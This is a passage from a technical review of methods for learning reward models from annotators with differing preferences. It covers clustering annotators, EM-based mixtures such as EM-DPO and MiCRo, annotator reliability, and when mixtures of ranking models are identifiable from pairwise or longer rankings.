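Mwai, Carlsson and Johansson (2025), in *Latent Preference Bandits*, compared clustering first with EM on simulated people with known rankings. For the first approach, they clustered people with K-means and then fitted a Bradley–Terry model to each cluster. They matched the recovered rankings to the true ones and measured the error by Kendall's tau. Clustering first compared favourably with EM, and its error fell as the number of people grew. This result is only partly relevant to preference labels, because the clustering step used numerical ratings, which hold more information than comparisons.

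The same researchers clustered people who had rated films on the website MovieLens into five groups. In one version of the data, the average person had rated about 444 of 6,236 films, and the researchers filled the gaps with zeros. Actual ratings were all above zero, so this treats an unseen film as worse than a hated one, and the clusters may largely reflect what people had watched. Filling gaps with zeros is safer for net wins, where zero is a neutral value.

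Another option is to estimate every annotator's scores at once without forming groups. Lu and Negahban (2014), in *Individualized Rank Aggregation using Nuclear Norm Regularization*, put the scores in a table Θ, with a row for each annotator and a column for each item. They choose the table that minimizes

$$\text{average logistic loss}(\Theta) + \lambda\,\lVert\Theta\rVert_{\text{nuc}}$$

The loss is the negative log-likelihood of the labels under the Bradley–Terry model. The nuclear norm in the second term is the sum of the table's singular values, and penalizing it favours tables in which every row is a combination of a few basic sets of scores. Subgroups are a special case in which each row equals one of these sets. The low-rank model can also represent an annotator whose preferences are halfway between those of people who like short answers and those of people who like long ones, whereas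 clustering would have to assign that annotator to one group.

If the true table has rank r, the squared error is at most of the order $r\,d\log d/N$, where N is the total number of comparisons and d is the average of the number of annotators and the number of items. Lu and Negahban ran simulations with rank 4 and 100, 150, 200 or 250 annotators, with an equal number of items each time. When plotted against $N/(r\,d\log d)$, the errors for all four sizes fell on nearly the same curve, as the formula predicts. For the largest size, $r\,d\log d$ is about 22 comparisons per annotator, although the formula leaves out constants.

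Wu and colleagues object that this bound covers the total error of the table and doesn't show how accurate the scores are for any one person. The method also returns no subgroups, so a developer who wants one reward model per subgroup would still have to cluster the rows afterwards. But the lack of groups is an advantage if tastes vary continuously.

### Careless annotators

Distances between net-win vectors depend on how consistently people choose as well as on what they prefer. The reliability parameter from earlier, which multiplies an annotator's score gaps, shows why. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) calls it a precision, $\gamma_u$:

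$$P(u \text{ chooses } i \text{ over } j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\gamma_u(s_i-s_j)}}$$

An annotator with a $\gamma_u$ of 0.25 has the same ranking as one with a $\gamma_u$ of 1, but their score gaps are a quarter of the size. The wins and losses in their comparisons come closer to cancelling out, so their net-win vector is shorter.

Suppose everyone thinks C is the worst of three responses. One subgroup gives A, B and C scores of 4, 3 and 0, and the other gives them 3, 4 and 0. In each subgroup, half the annotators are careful ($\gamma_u=1$) and half are careless ($\gamma_u=0.25$). The table shows each response's expected net wins when an annotator judges each pair once.

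| Annotator | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, prefers A | 1.43 | 0.44 | −1.87 |
| Careful, prefers B | 0.44 | 1.43 | −1.87 |
| Careless, prefers A | 0.59 | 0.23 | −0.82 |
| Careless, prefers B | 0.23 | 0.59 | −0.82 |

The two careless vectors are 0.50 apart, although these annotators disagree about the best response. A careful and a careless annotator who both prefer A are 1.36 apart. K-means looks for the clusters with the smallest total squared distance to their centres. With two clusters, grouping annotators by care gives a total of 1.09 and grouping them by preference gives 1.85, so k-means will separate the careful annotators from the careless ones. More comparisons make this mistake more certain, because they bring each annotator's vector closer to its expected value.

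A developer who then trained one reward model per cluster would get two models that both rate A and B equally. The models would differ only in how far below A and B they rate C, and each would blend the two preferences that clustering was meant to separate.

Workload has a similar effect. An annotator who labels twice as many comparisons has a vector about twice as long. Dividing the vector by the number of comparisons corrects for this, but not for differences in care. Dividing each vector by its own length corrects for both and leaves only its direction. The careful and careless annotators who prefer A are then 0.05 apart, while careful annotators with different preferences are 0.58 apart, and K-means finds the right subgroups.

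Rescaling also magnifies noise for annotators whose vectors are short. If someone clicks at random, their vector points in an arbitrary direction, but rescaling makes it as long as anyone else's. An analyst could exclude annotators unless their vectors are longer than random clicking would produce, but this test is weak when data are scarce. With 50 comparisons among 100 items, the expected squared length (without the $1/\sqrt m$) is 100 for random clicks, with a standard deviation of about 14, and only 132 for someone who follows a random ranking perfectly.

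A small $\gamma_u$ doesn't prove that an annotator is careless. The formula contains only the product of $\gamma_u$ and the score gap, so a careful annotator who sees little difference between the responses produces the same pattern of labels as a careless one. Repeat labels don't distinguish the two, since both would contradict themselves equally often. A "no preference" button might, if the careful annotator uses it.

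### Models of reliability

Other methods estimate how reliable each annotator is while they fit a single ranking, because treating everyone as equally consistent can distort the results. *Heterogeneity in General Multinomial Choice Models* (2020) makes this point about the standard statistical model of choice, which assumes the same amount of noise for every decision-maker. CrowdBT, a variant of the Bradley–Terry model, gives less weight to inconsistent annotators. *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) combines the Bradley–Terry model with a Bayesian estimate of each rater's quality.

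*Inferring object rankings based on noisy pairwise comparisons from multiple annotators* (Gupta and Narayanan, 2018) assumes that each pair has one true order, which annotator k reverses with probability $r_k$. Its EM algorithm estimates the true order from the items' features and everyone's labels, then re-estimates each $r_k$ from how often annotator k disagrees with that order. Because disagreement raises $r_k$, models like this can treat a minority preference as poor work.

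Suppose 70% of annotators always choose the shorter answer and 30% always choose the longer one. If the algorithm converges to the majority's order as the true one, it will give members of the minority an $r_k$ close to 1, which effectively inverts their labels. With an $r_k$ of 0.9, a vote for the longer answer counts as nine-to-one evidence that the shorter one is better. The minority would appear in the results as annotators who are consistently wrong.

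*A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) notes that models of differing preferences mostly assume that all comparisons are equally reliable. The paper itself models only reliability, which it treats as separate from preference, and its judges are language models.

An analyst can allow for both by giving each subgroup its own scores and each annotator their own precision:

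$$P(u \text{ chooses } i \text{ over } j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\gamma_u\left(s_i^{(h_u)}-s_j^{(h_u)}\right)}}$$

where $h_u$ is the subgroup that annotator u belongs to. Rescaled net-win vectors would give a first guess at the subgroups, after which maximum likelihood could estimate the scores and precisions within each. The average precision in a subgroup has to be fixed, for example at 1, because doubling every $\gamma_u$ and halving every score would leave the probabilities unchanged.

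Mwai and colleagues instead define a group by its shared order of preferences, so members can use different rating scales. For example, two patients with the same disease may rank treatments identically but rate their symptoms differently. However, the K-means step clusters the raw ratings, which depend on each person's scale. In the film experiments, groups learned this way performed almost as well as the reference groups but introduced some bias, especially when people's scales differed.

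### When annotators share no items

In most reward-model data, annotators label different prompts, so their net-win vectors have no overlapping entries. The idea still works if we describe responses by features of the text, such as length, tone or a language model's internal representation $\phi(x,y)$. For an annotator with $N_u$ labels, the equivalent of the net-win vector is

$$T_u = \frac{1}{N_u}\sum_{\text{labels of } u}\big[\phi(\text{chosen}) - \phi(\text{rejected})\big]$$

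If the features only record which item a response is, this is the ordinary net-win vector, apart from its scale. If one feature is length in hundreds of words, an annotator who picks the shorter response in 40 of 50 pairs, where the two responses always differ by 100 words, has a length entry of −0.6. Another annotator with a similar entry probably also prefers shorter responses, even if the two have never seen the same prompt.

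The features have to capture what people disagree about, and annotators need to see similar kinds of pairs. If the longer answers in one annotator's batch are usually also the correct ones, an annotator who cares only about correctness will appear to like length. Fitting a separate set of reward weights $\eta_u$ for each annotator can correct this, provided the batch has enough pairs in which the longer answer is wrong. Liu, Ghaffari and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Clustering of Preference Learning with Active-data Augmentation*, cluster people by their fitted weights, using a threshold for how similar two people must be. With thousands of features and a few hundred labels per person, the individual weights would be too noisy to compare, so an analyst would first have to reduce the number of features. Mixtures built on language models can learn the features and the subgroups together.

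The January 2026 study *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* clusters annotators using learned features. It uses the Reddit TL;DR dataset, in which people compared summaries of Reddit posts. Forty annotators appear in both the training and test sets, and they made about 78,500 training comparisons, an average of nearly 2,000 each. The researchers trained GPT-Neo-1.3B, a small language model, together with an embedding (a short list of numbers) for each annotator. They compared the embeddings by cosine similarity, which depends on their direction but not their length.

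In the main test, 21 annotators with 16-number embeddings were divided into two groups, and a reward model was trained for each group. The table shows how often each model picked the response the annotator preferred.

| Reward model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One model for all 21 annotators | 52.1% |
| Model for group 1 | 53.2% |
| Model for group 2 | 52.7% |

All three models are barely better than guessing, which would give 50%. The study reports no error bars. If each group had 5,000 test comparisons, the standard error of its accuracy would be about 0.7 percentage points, which is larger than one of the two improvements. The study also doesn't report the single model's accuracy on each group, so one group may have been easier to predict.

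The embeddings themselves provide little evidence of subgroups, because the similarities the study reports between annotators are no higher than we would expect by chance. With eight numbers per annotator, two of the 21 annotators have a similarity of 0.80, but 21 annotators form 210 pairs, and we would expect about one pair of random vectors of that length to be at least that similar. With 16 numbers, the highest similarity listed for the 21 annotators is 0.45, which about seven random pairs would exceed. For all 40 annotators, who form 780 pairs, the highest listed is 0.68, and we would again expect about one random pair to be at least that similar. The researchers describe the work as preliminary. A useful next step would be to divide the same annotators into two groups at random and check whether models trained on those groups do any worse.

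## When mixed rankings can be separated

Clustering annotators requires several labels from each one. When a dataset has only one label per person, or its labels are anonymous, an analyst can still fit a mixture model to the pooled data and get subgroups with scores and weights. However, entirely different subgroups might explain the same data equally well. In that case, collecting more labels of the same kind would never show which subgroups are real.

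### Identifiable mixtures

A mixture model is identifiable if two different mixtures never give the same probabilities to everything an analyst could observe. In symbols, whenever

$$\sum_h w_h\,P(\sigma\mid s^{(h)}) \;=\; \sum_h w'_h\,P(\sigma\mid s'^{(h)}) \quad\text{for every ranking } \sigma,$$

the two sides must contain the same sets of scores with the same weights. The definition assumes unlimited data, so it ignores sampling error completely.

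Renumbering the subgroups doesn't change the population. An analyst can call the annotators who like short answers subgroup 1 and those who like long answers subgroup 2, or the other way round. *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models* (Zhao, Piech and Xia, 2016) therefore treats two mixtures as equal if they differ only in how they number the subgroups. It also requires that every subgroup have a positive weight and that no two subgroups have the same scores. Otherwise, an analyst could split one subgroup into two identical halves and call the result a new mixture.

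The pooled votes on short and long answers fail this test because a single Bradley–Terry model fits them as well as a model with the two true subgroups does.

### Four responses and two explanations

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MoPLEx*, give an example with two mixtures of rankings of four responses. In one mixture, half the annotators rank the responses ABCD and half rank them BADC. In the other, half rank them ABDC and half BACD. Everyone follows their ranking without error. The table shows which response each ranking favours in every pair.

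| Pair | ABCD | BADC | ABDC | BACD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | A | B | A | B |
| A–C | A | A | A | A |
| A–D | A | A | A | A |
| B–C | B | B | B | B |
| B–D | B | B | B | B |
| C–D | C | D | D | C |

In both mixtures, the rankings split evenly on A–B and C–D and all agree on the other four pairs, so anonymous pairwise labels can't separate the mixtures. Rankings of three items can't separate them either. Leaving out D turns both mixtures into ABC and BAC, leaving out C gives ABD and BAD, leaving out B gives ACD and ADC, and leaving out A gives BCD and BDC.

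The mixtures differ only in how the two disputed pairs are combined. In the first, annotators who prefer A to B also prefer C to D, while in the second they prefer D to C. Only a ranking of all four responses includes both pairs. A developer who guessed the wrong mixture would train two models on rankings that no annotator holds.

### The limit on short rankings

Similar ambiguity arises when annotators make errors. Zhao and colleagues proved that a mixture of k Plackett–Luce models is not identifiable if there are at most 2k−1 items. *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders* (Zhao and Xia, 2019) extended this result to rankings of part of a longer list. If nobody ranks more than three items at a time, some mixtures of two subgroups cannot be separated even when the full list has 100 items.

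For two subgroups and three items (A, B and C), the recipe in the proof gives an example in which all annotators consider B and C equally good, and the subgroups differ only in how often they put A first.

| Mixture | Subgroups | A first | A second | A third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% of annotators put A first 20% of the time; 80% put it first 60% of the time | 52.0% | 29.3% | 18.7% |
| 2 | 70% of annotators put A first 40% of the time; 30% put it first 80% of the time | 52.0% | 29.3% | 18.7% |

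Because B and C are tied, the probability of a ranking depends only on A's place. With m items, each possible subgroup can therefore be described by a list of m numbers, one for each place A can take. Zhao and colleagues take 2k possible subgroups. If 2k is greater than m, some combination of their lists, with positive and negative weights, adds up to zero. Moving the negative terms to the other side of the equation produces two mixtures that give each ranking the same probability. The scores and weights are chosen so that each side has exactly k subgroups.

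The limit is exact for two subgroups, since rankings of four items always identify them. For three or more, Zhao and Xia still described the question as open in 2019. Even identifiable mixtures of two subgroups can be very hard to separate in practice. If we add a fourth item that ties with B and C, A comes second 27.4% of the time in mixture 1 and 25.9% of the time in mixture 2. The difference is no larger for any other place, so an analyst would need thousands of rankings to tell the mixtures apart.

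Zhao and colleagues point out that the limit casts doubt on Gormley and Murphy's (2008) analysis of an Irish election, which fitted four voting blocs to rankings of five candidates. With four blocs, the limit applies unless the rankings cover at least eight candidates, so a different set of blocs might explain the ballots equally well.

Li and colleagues illustrated the problem with a simulation in which each response is a list of k numbers and each subgroup ranks responses by a different number. They fitted mixtures to up to 100,000 rankings, then checked how often the model assigned new rankings to the right subgroup. With pairwise labels and three or four subgroups, the model did about as well as guessing, while longer rankings gave much better results. But part of the difficulty is separate from identifiability, because a single pairwise label usually fits more than one subgroup. If the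 numbers are independent and never tie, even an analyst who knew which number each of three subgroups used would assign only 58% of labels to the right subgroup.

### Some mixtures and almost all mixtures

The 2k−1 limit shows that some mixtures can't be told apart, but not how common they are. A model is generically identifiable if such mixtures have measure zero. Scores and weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution then have zero probability of producing one, just as a random point in a square has zero probability of lying on a given line.

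Zhao and colleagues proved that almost all mixtures of up to ⌊(m−2)/2⌋! subgroups can be separated (generic identifiability) using full rankings of m items, if m is at least six. With ten items, the result covers up to 24 subgroups, although some mixtures of six or more subgroups cannot be separated.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Identifiability of Mixtures of Ranking Models*, proved that almost all mixtures of two subgroups are identifiable from any one of three kinds of anonymous data:

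- pairwise comparisons of at least five items;
- choices of the best of three, from a list of at least four items;
- full rankings of at least four items.

The result for pairs is the most surprising, because any two labels may come from different people. Four items are too few because their six win rates give six equations, but two subgroups have seven unknowns: three score gaps each, plus a weight. Five items give ten equations for nine unknowns. Having enough equations doesn't guarantee a single solution, so Zhang and colleagues used algebra software to check one mixture over five items. Its equations had only two solutions, the true mixture and the same mixture with the subgroups swapped. They extended this to almost all mixtures over five items using a theorem they derived from algebraic geometry, then to larger sets by adding one item at a time.

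With anonymous pairs, the information that separates mixtures can come entirely from the shape of the noise. Suppose the annotators in the four-response example follow the Bradley–Terry model, with scores of 3, 2, 1 and 0 for their first to last choices. A now beats C 88% of the time in the first mixture and 84% in the second. The score gap between A and C averages 2 in both mixtures, but in the first it is 2 for every annotator, while in the second it is 3 for half of them and 1 for the rest. The win rates differ only because the model's win probability is a curved function of the score gap. If real annotators' errors follow a slightly different curve, an analyst could mistake that for a difference in subgroups.

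Generic identifiability is also a weaker guarantee for data with item groups. Mixtures in which two items have exactly equal scores have measure zero, so the theorem would hold even if none of them were identifiable. The inseparable mixtures in the table above, for instance, depend on the tie between B and C.

### Choosing among three responses

These results are for fixed items, each with its own score. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2026) instead computes scores from text features, with separate weights $\eta$ for each annotator. The question is whether one label from each of an unlimited number of annotators would be enough to learn how $\eta$ varies across the population.

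With pairwise labels, the answer is no. Suppose half the annotators have weights $\eta$ and the other half have the exact opposite, $-\eta$. If u is the score gap between two responses under $\eta$, the first response wins with probability

$$\frac12\cdot\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}+\frac12\cdot\frac{1}{1+e^{u}}=\frac12$$

This is true for every pair and every $\eta$, so a deeply divided population produces the same labels as an indifferent one. Unequal splits have the same problem, as in the earlier 60/40 vote. This is consistent with the result of Zhang and colleagues, whose exceptions include exact opposites.

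Adding a third option can distinguish annotators with opposing preferences from indifferent ones, even when the two groups look the same in pairwise comparisons. Suppose half the annotators prefer long answers and half prefer short ones, both with a score gap of 2. Offered one long answer and two equally short ones, the first half pick the long answer 79% of the time and the second half 6%, for an average of 43%. Indifferent annotators would pick it 33% of the time. The average is higher for the divided group because annotators who prefer short answers split their choices between two.

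Chidambaram and colleagues restate a general theorem that Fox and colleagues proved in 2012 for models of consumer choice. One choice of the best of three or more options per person is enough to identify the distribution of $\eta$, under these assumptions:

- Scores are weighted sums of known features.
- The features can vary continuously in every direction around zero.
- Annotators' weights are independent of the prompts and responses they see.
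- The averages of the powers of $\eta$ (its moments) don't grow too quickly, a condition that normal and uniform distributions satisfy.

The idea of the proof is to look at responses with nearly equal scores. If one response is ahead by a small gap u and any others are tied, its chances of winning against one and two alternatives are

$$\frac{e^u}{e^u+1}=\frac12+\frac{u}{4}-\frac{u^3}{48}+\cdots \qquad\qquad \frac{e^u}{e^u+2}=\frac13+\frac{2u}{9}+\frac{u^2}{27}-\frac{u^3}{81}+\cdots$$

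Averaging over annotators replaces u, u² and u³ with their averages. The first series contains only odd powers, which cancel when tastes are opposite. The second contains every power, including u², which measures how strongly people feel regardless of which side they are on. An analyst with unlimited data could recover the averages of all the powers, called moments, by varying the features. The last assumption ensures that only one distribution has those moments.

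This theorem is consistent with Zhao and Xia's result that rankings of three can't always identify two subgroups, because their items are fixed, while the theorem allows unlimited new ones. Suppose A in the earlier table differs from B and C only in length, and a developer writes a version of A with half the difference. If scores are linear in length, every score gap halves. The new version then ranks first 42.4% of the time under mixture 1 and 43.2% under mixture 2, so the two mixtures no longer produce identical ranking frequencies. For real text, both the linear scores and the continuous variation are idealizations. Chidambaram and colleagues list more general reward models as an open question.

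They also tested three-way choices on simulated users, each with one of three personalities, two of which were exact opposites. Each user gave one label, and their method trained a language model for each subgroup it inferred. For the two opposite personalities, the best of these models predicted choices with 51.5% and 55.0% accuracy after training on pairs, and 58.4% for both after training on three-way choices. For the third personality, accuracy fell from 65.1% to 63.4%. Models trained with the true personalities known reached between 71% and 77%. A third option helped with the opposite personalities, where pairs fail in theory, but most of the gap to the models trained with known personalities remained. Some of the gain may have come from the extra information in each label, since choosing one of three responses means rejecting two instead of one.

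### Labels linked to one annotator

The abstract of the same paper extends the negative result for pairs to any finite amount of data per user, but the proof covers only one label per user. Two labels per annotator are enough to distinguish the divided population from the indifferent one. If everyone judges two pairs, each with a long and a short answer and again a gap of 2, the long answer is picked both times in 40% of cases in the divided population and 25% in the indifferent one.

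This holds more generally. If an annotator's errors on two pairs are independent, the probability of a given combination of answers includes products of odd powers of the two gaps. These products supply the even powers that are missing from single labels. Under the theorem's other assumptions, two pairwise labels per annotator are therefore enough to identify the whole distribution of $\eta$. (Repeating one comparison reveals persistent disagreement for the same reason.)

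Linked labels also require much less data in the four-response example. With scores of 3, 2, 1 and 0 as before, an annotator who judges both A–B and C–D will choose A and C, or B and D, 61% of the time in the first mixture and 39% in the second. About 40 annotators would give an 80% chance of telling the mixtures apart at the 5% significance level. With anonymous labels, the same chance would require about 580 votes on A against C, and the analyst would have to assume that the Bradley–Terry curve has exactly the right shape.

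This explains why Wu and colleagues could recover subgroups from pairwise comparisons alone. Their net-win vectors combine many labels from each annotator, which preserves the links between one person's comparisons that anonymous data lose. Longer rankings also preserve these links. Zhang and colleagues note that a ranking of n items contains n−1 comparisons known to come from the same person.

Learning each individual's weights takes far more data than learning how weights vary across the population. Chidambaram and colleagues show that an annotator's weights $\eta$ can be recovered from pairs of responses if the differences within pairs cover every feature, which requires at least as many pairs as features. A model with 4,096 features therefore needs at least 4,096 pairs per annotator, and more in practice because each label is noisy.

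### Lengthening rankings with generated responses

The rankings in many existing datasets are too short. UltraFeedback, for example, ranks four responses to each prompt by helpfulness, honesty, instruction-following and truthfulness. If each criterion counts as a subgroup, k is 4, and each ranking would need at least eight responses to avoid the limit.

MoPLEx tries to solve this without collecting new judgements. Before training, a language model writes extra responses to each prompt. The method places them all below the existing responses, with no order among themselves. If an annotator preferred A to B and the model adds E and F, the Plackett–Luce probability becomes

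$$\frac{e^{s_A}}{e^{s_A}+e^{s_B}+Z}\cdot\frac{e^{s_B}}{e^{s_B}+Z},\qquad Z=e^{s_E}+e^{s_F}$$

The method must assume that every subgroup would rank the added responses last. Li and colleagues argue that this is likely because the added responses come from a model without preference training. To check, they trained a ranking model for each UltraFeedback criterion and used it to score the added responses. Over 81% scored below the existing responses, and none reached the top two places. However, these scores come from trained models, not annotators. Even by this measure, nearly a fifth of the added responses may be in the wrong place. Li and colleagues acknowledge that some can deserve a higher rank.

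They also offer a proof that lengthened rankings identify a mixture of k subgroups, if at least k generated responses are added and their scores differ within each subgroup. The second condition seems easy to meet, since they found no equal scores when they set the language model to produce highly varied text. But the proof relies on the probabilities of rankings with a generated response on top, and the lengthened data never contain such rankings. One case in the proof also assumes that some rows of a matrix are combinations of others, then concludes that all the rows are independent, which contradicts that assumption.

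A more basic problem is that the added order comes from the method's own rule and is the same for every annotator. In the four-response example, rankings of A, B and C are an equal mix of ABC and BAC under both explanations. Adding E at the bottom gives ABCE and BACE under both, so the longer rankings are just as ambiguous.

The formula leads to the same conclusion. Lowering the scores of E and F always makes the lengthened ranking more probable, and as Z approaches zero, that probability approaches the ordinary probability that A beats B. If the scores can vary freely, two mixtures that fit the original rankings equally well can therefore fit the lengthened rankings equally well. The added responses may still help a language model learn to recognize poor responses, but they would provide new evidence about subgroups only if annotators ranked them, because annotators could then disagree about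 where they belong.

The table shows what developers could recover from unlimited data of each kind if annotators made all the judgements.

| Data | Fixed items, two subgroups | Scores from text features, any mix of tastes |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymous pairs | Almost all mixtures, with at least five items | Not the full distribution, because opposite tastes cancel |
| Several pairs per annotator | Subgroups and most of their members, with enough pairs each | The distribution of tastes from two pairs each; individual tastes from many |
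| Choices of the best of three | Almost all mixtures, with at least four items | The distribution of tastes, under the assumptions listed above |
| Rankings of four | Every mixture | The distribution of tastes, under the same assumptions |

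## Fitting mixtures with language models

Even when the data identify a mixture, an analyst still has to find it. If a language model produces the scores, each group can have millions of adjustable weights, and there are too many ways to divide the annotators to try them all. Expectation–maximization (EM) avoids this search by starting from a rough guess and improving it in rounds. *Users as Annotators* (2025) recounts that Dawid and Skene used EM in 1979 to estimate true labels and annotators' error rates together.

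### One round of EM

Each round has two steps. The first keeps the groups' scores and weights fixed and computes the probability that annotator u belongs to group h:

$$\rho_{u,h}=\frac{w_h\prod_{j}P_h(\text{label } j \text{ of } u)}{\sum_{g}w_g\prod_{j}P_g(\text{label } j \text{ of } u)}$$

Here $P_h$ is the probability that group h's model gives to a label. The second step keeps the probabilities $\rho_{u,h}$ fixed and refits the groups, where n is the number of annotators:

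$$w_h\leftarrow\frac1n\sum_u\rho_{u,h},\qquad s^{(h)}\leftarrow\arg\max_{s}\sum_u\rho_{u,h}\sum_j\log P_s(\text{label } j \text{ of } u)$$

The refit is ordinary maximum likelihood with weighted labels. If an annotator has an 88% chance of belonging to group 1, each of their labels has a weight of 0.88 in the refit for group 1 and 0.12 in the refit for group 2.

Suppose four annotators each compare a short answer with a long one on five prompts, and choose the short answer 5, 4, 1 and 0 times. The starting guess is that there are two equally large groups, with group 1 picking short answers 60% of the time and group 2 picking them 40% of the time. Annotator 1's labels have a probability of $0.6^5$, or 0.078, under group 1 and $0.4^5$, or 0.010, under group 2. Annotator 1 therefore belongs to group 1 with probability 0.078/(0.078 + 0.010), or 88%.

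| Annotator | Short answers chosen | Chance of group 1, first round | Chance of group 1, second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 of 5 | 88% | 99.8% |
| 2 | 4 of 5 | 77% | 97.5% |
| 3 | 1 of 5 | 23% | 2.5% |
| 4 | 0 of 5 | 12% | 0.2% |

In the first refit, the 20 labels have a total weight of 10 in group 1, and short answers account for 7.7 of it. Group 1 now picks short answers 77% of the time, and group 2 picks them 23% of the time. These rates change to 89% and 11% in the second round, then settle at 90% and 10%. The score gap in group 1 grows from 0.4 to 1.2, then to 2.1, and ends at 2.2.

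### Assigning labels or annotators

The product in the first formula runs over all of an annotator's labels. If the labels are anonymous, EM has to assign each label separately, so the product has only one factor.

This makes a large difference in the example. Ten of the 20 labels favour the short answer. Without names, each of these has a 60% chance of coming from group 1, and each of the other ten has a 40% chance. The refit again gives group 1 a total weight of 10, of which labels favouring the short answer contribute 6, so the rate stays at 60%. EM makes no progress because the starting guess already fits the pooled 50% perfectly. Anonymous labels on many different pairs give EM more information, within the limits described in the previous section.

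Assigning whole annotators to groups assumes that a person belongs to the same group on every prompt, although someone may want short answers to factual questions and long ones to requests for advice. It can also make EM overconfident early on. If 20 of an annotator's 32 labels fit group 1 slightly better (60% against 40%) and the other 12 fit group 2 better by the same margin, the first round already puts that annotator in group 1 with 96% probability.

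### Why starting values matter

EM can't separate groups that start out identical. If both groups in the example began with a 50% rate, every annotator would have a 50% chance of belonging to either, both refits would use the same weighted labels, and both rates would stay at 50%.

EM can settle on a poor solution even when the starting groups differ. Suppose half the annotators prefer short answers and half prefer long ones, and they choose accordingly 90% of the time. Independently, half prefer a formal tone and half a casual one, and they choose accordingly 80% of the time. Everyone judges ten pairs that differ in length and ten that differ in tone. If the model has only two groups, dividing annotators by length preference fits the labels best. But if the starting groups differ in tone preference, EM uses the ten tone labels to assign nearly every annotator to one group with high confidence.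 Any slight difference in length preference between the groups then shrinks to about a third of its size each round, and EM settles on the division by tone.

The usual remedy is to run EM from several starting points and keep the solution with the highest likelihood. With language models, each additional start means training every group's model again.

### A policy for each type of annotator

Chidambaram and colleagues apply EM to DPO in EM-DPO. The method takes preference labels that record who gave them, either as pairwise comparisons or as choices of the best of several responses. It returns one language model per hidden group of annotators and each annotator's probability of belonging to each group. Group h's score for a response is the usual DPO quantity, $\beta\log(\pi_h/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, computed from the group's own language model. The refit is DPO with weighted labels.

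All the language models start as copies of the same one, so every score is initially zero and EM would keep the models identical. Chidambaram and colleagues therefore take the first assignments from K-means clustering. They acknowledge that EM is sensitive to this choice and may converge to a saddle point, a solution with better ones nearby. They suggest that annotators' demographics, or guesses by another language model, might provide better starting groups.

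Memory use grows in proportion to the number of groups, and computing time grows at least as fast. The experiments used Mistral 7B on eight H100 GPUs. One run of DPO took about 15 minutes, and EM ran for five rounds. If refitting one group's model takes one DPO run, four groups would need 20 runs, which would take about five hours, or 40 GPU-hours.

One experiment used opinion polls from Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan to simulate 1,500 users. Each user's answers to 32 questions followed the answer frequencies in their country's poll. The table shows how often the trained models preferred the answer users chose. For methods with several language models, it gives the result of the best model for each country.

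| Method | Britain | Indonesia | Mexico | Pakistan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One DPO model | 68.1% | 73.2% | 75.4% | 75.4% |
| K-means, then DPO per cluster | 70.2% | 71.8% | 74.7% | 76.5% |
| EM-DPO | 71.0% | 71.5% | 74.7% | 76.7% |
| DPO with countries known | 70.3% | 74.0% | 73.8% | 77.9% |

EM-DPO's average is only half a percentage point above the single model's, and the single model did better for Indonesia and Mexico. Even knowing everyone's country added only one point, so this dataset leaves little room for any grouping method to help. The experiments used 256 evaluation examples. If each figure in the table comes from that many, its standard error is almost three points.

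EM-DPO had larger reward margins (the average score gap between chosen and rejected answers) than the single model, at 0.85 to 1.62 compared with 0.61 to 1.19. Its margins were also larger than those of the models trained with the countries known, which Chidambaram and colleagues take as a sign that EM found further structure within countries. Accuracy did not rise in the same way, so a simpler possibility is that five rounds of training produced larger scores.

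In the experiment with three personalities, each user gave only one label, so EM-DPO could not link multiple labels from the same user. When trained on three-way choices, it beat a single DPO model by 5 and 7 points for the two opposite personalities. For the third, it scored 63.4%, while the single model scored 66.6%.

### Reward models with weights that depend on the prompt

Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *MiCRo*, need no record of who gave each label. Their method fits several reward models and lets the weights depend on the prompt x:

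$$P(a \text{ beats } b \mid x)=\sum_h w_h(x)\,\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s^{(h)}(x,a)-s^{(h)}(x,b))}}$$

A small neural network called a router computes the weights. The mixture can then rely mainly on one reward model for a coding question and on another for a poem request, even if the same person labeled both.

MiCRo trains the reward models and their weights together, without a separate assignment step, by following the gradient of the log-likelihood. A penalty on uneven weights keeps one reward model from dominating the mixture. This still resembles EM, because the log-likelihood gradient multiplies each reward model's own gradient by the probability that the label belongs to that model's group.

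A second stage adapts the router to what a user wants. It uses 50 labelled pairs for each criterion, and every pair comes with a sentence of context, such as a request for clear, easy-to-follow instructions. For each pair, MiCRo multiplies each reward model's current weight by $e^{-\text{loss}/\tau}$, where the loss is the negative log of the probability the model gave to the correct label, and rescales the weights to add up to 1. It then trains the router to predict these weights from the prompt and context. With the values Shen and colleagues chose for $\tau$, 0.001 and 0.0001, nearly all the weight goes to the reward model that gave the correct label the highest probability, even if it gave 70% and the next gave 60%.

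The method needs little compute because all the reward models share one frozen network of 3 billion parameters, and each adds only a final layer that turns the network's output into a score. The first stage took up to four hours on four A6000 GPUs.

Shen and colleagues tested MiCRo on datasets that score responses by several criteria. They turned each criterion's scores into pairwise labels, mixed the labels, and removed training pairs that had the same label under every criterion. On RPR, a dataset with nine criteria, ten reward models specialized clearly. The table compares two of them with a single reward model.

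| Criterion | Single reward model | Reward model 4 | Reward model 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 47% | 100% | 28% |
| Scientific rigor | 33% | 95% | 21% |
| Factual accuracy | 42% | 96% | 31% |
| Creativity | 68% | 33% | 90% |
| Storytelling | 84% | 35% | 88% |
| Linguistic creativity | 87% | 28% | 95% |

However, MiCRo mainly found one division, between precise and imaginative writing, rather than nine separate criteria. Of the ten reward models, three resemble model 4 (including model 4 itself), six resemble model 8 to varying degrees (including model 8 itself), and one does fairly well on most criteria.

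After the second stage, MiCRo's accuracy on RPR averaged 82.2%, compared with 65.9% for the single reward model. This comparison is uneven because MiCRo's router uses the context and the single model doesn't. A mixture with fixed weights, which also doesn't use the context, reached 78.4%, so much of the gain may be due to an unusually poor single model. With a larger, 8-billion-parameter network, MiCRo reached 84.4%, while the fixed mixture fell to 60.6%, slightly below the single model's 62.2%.

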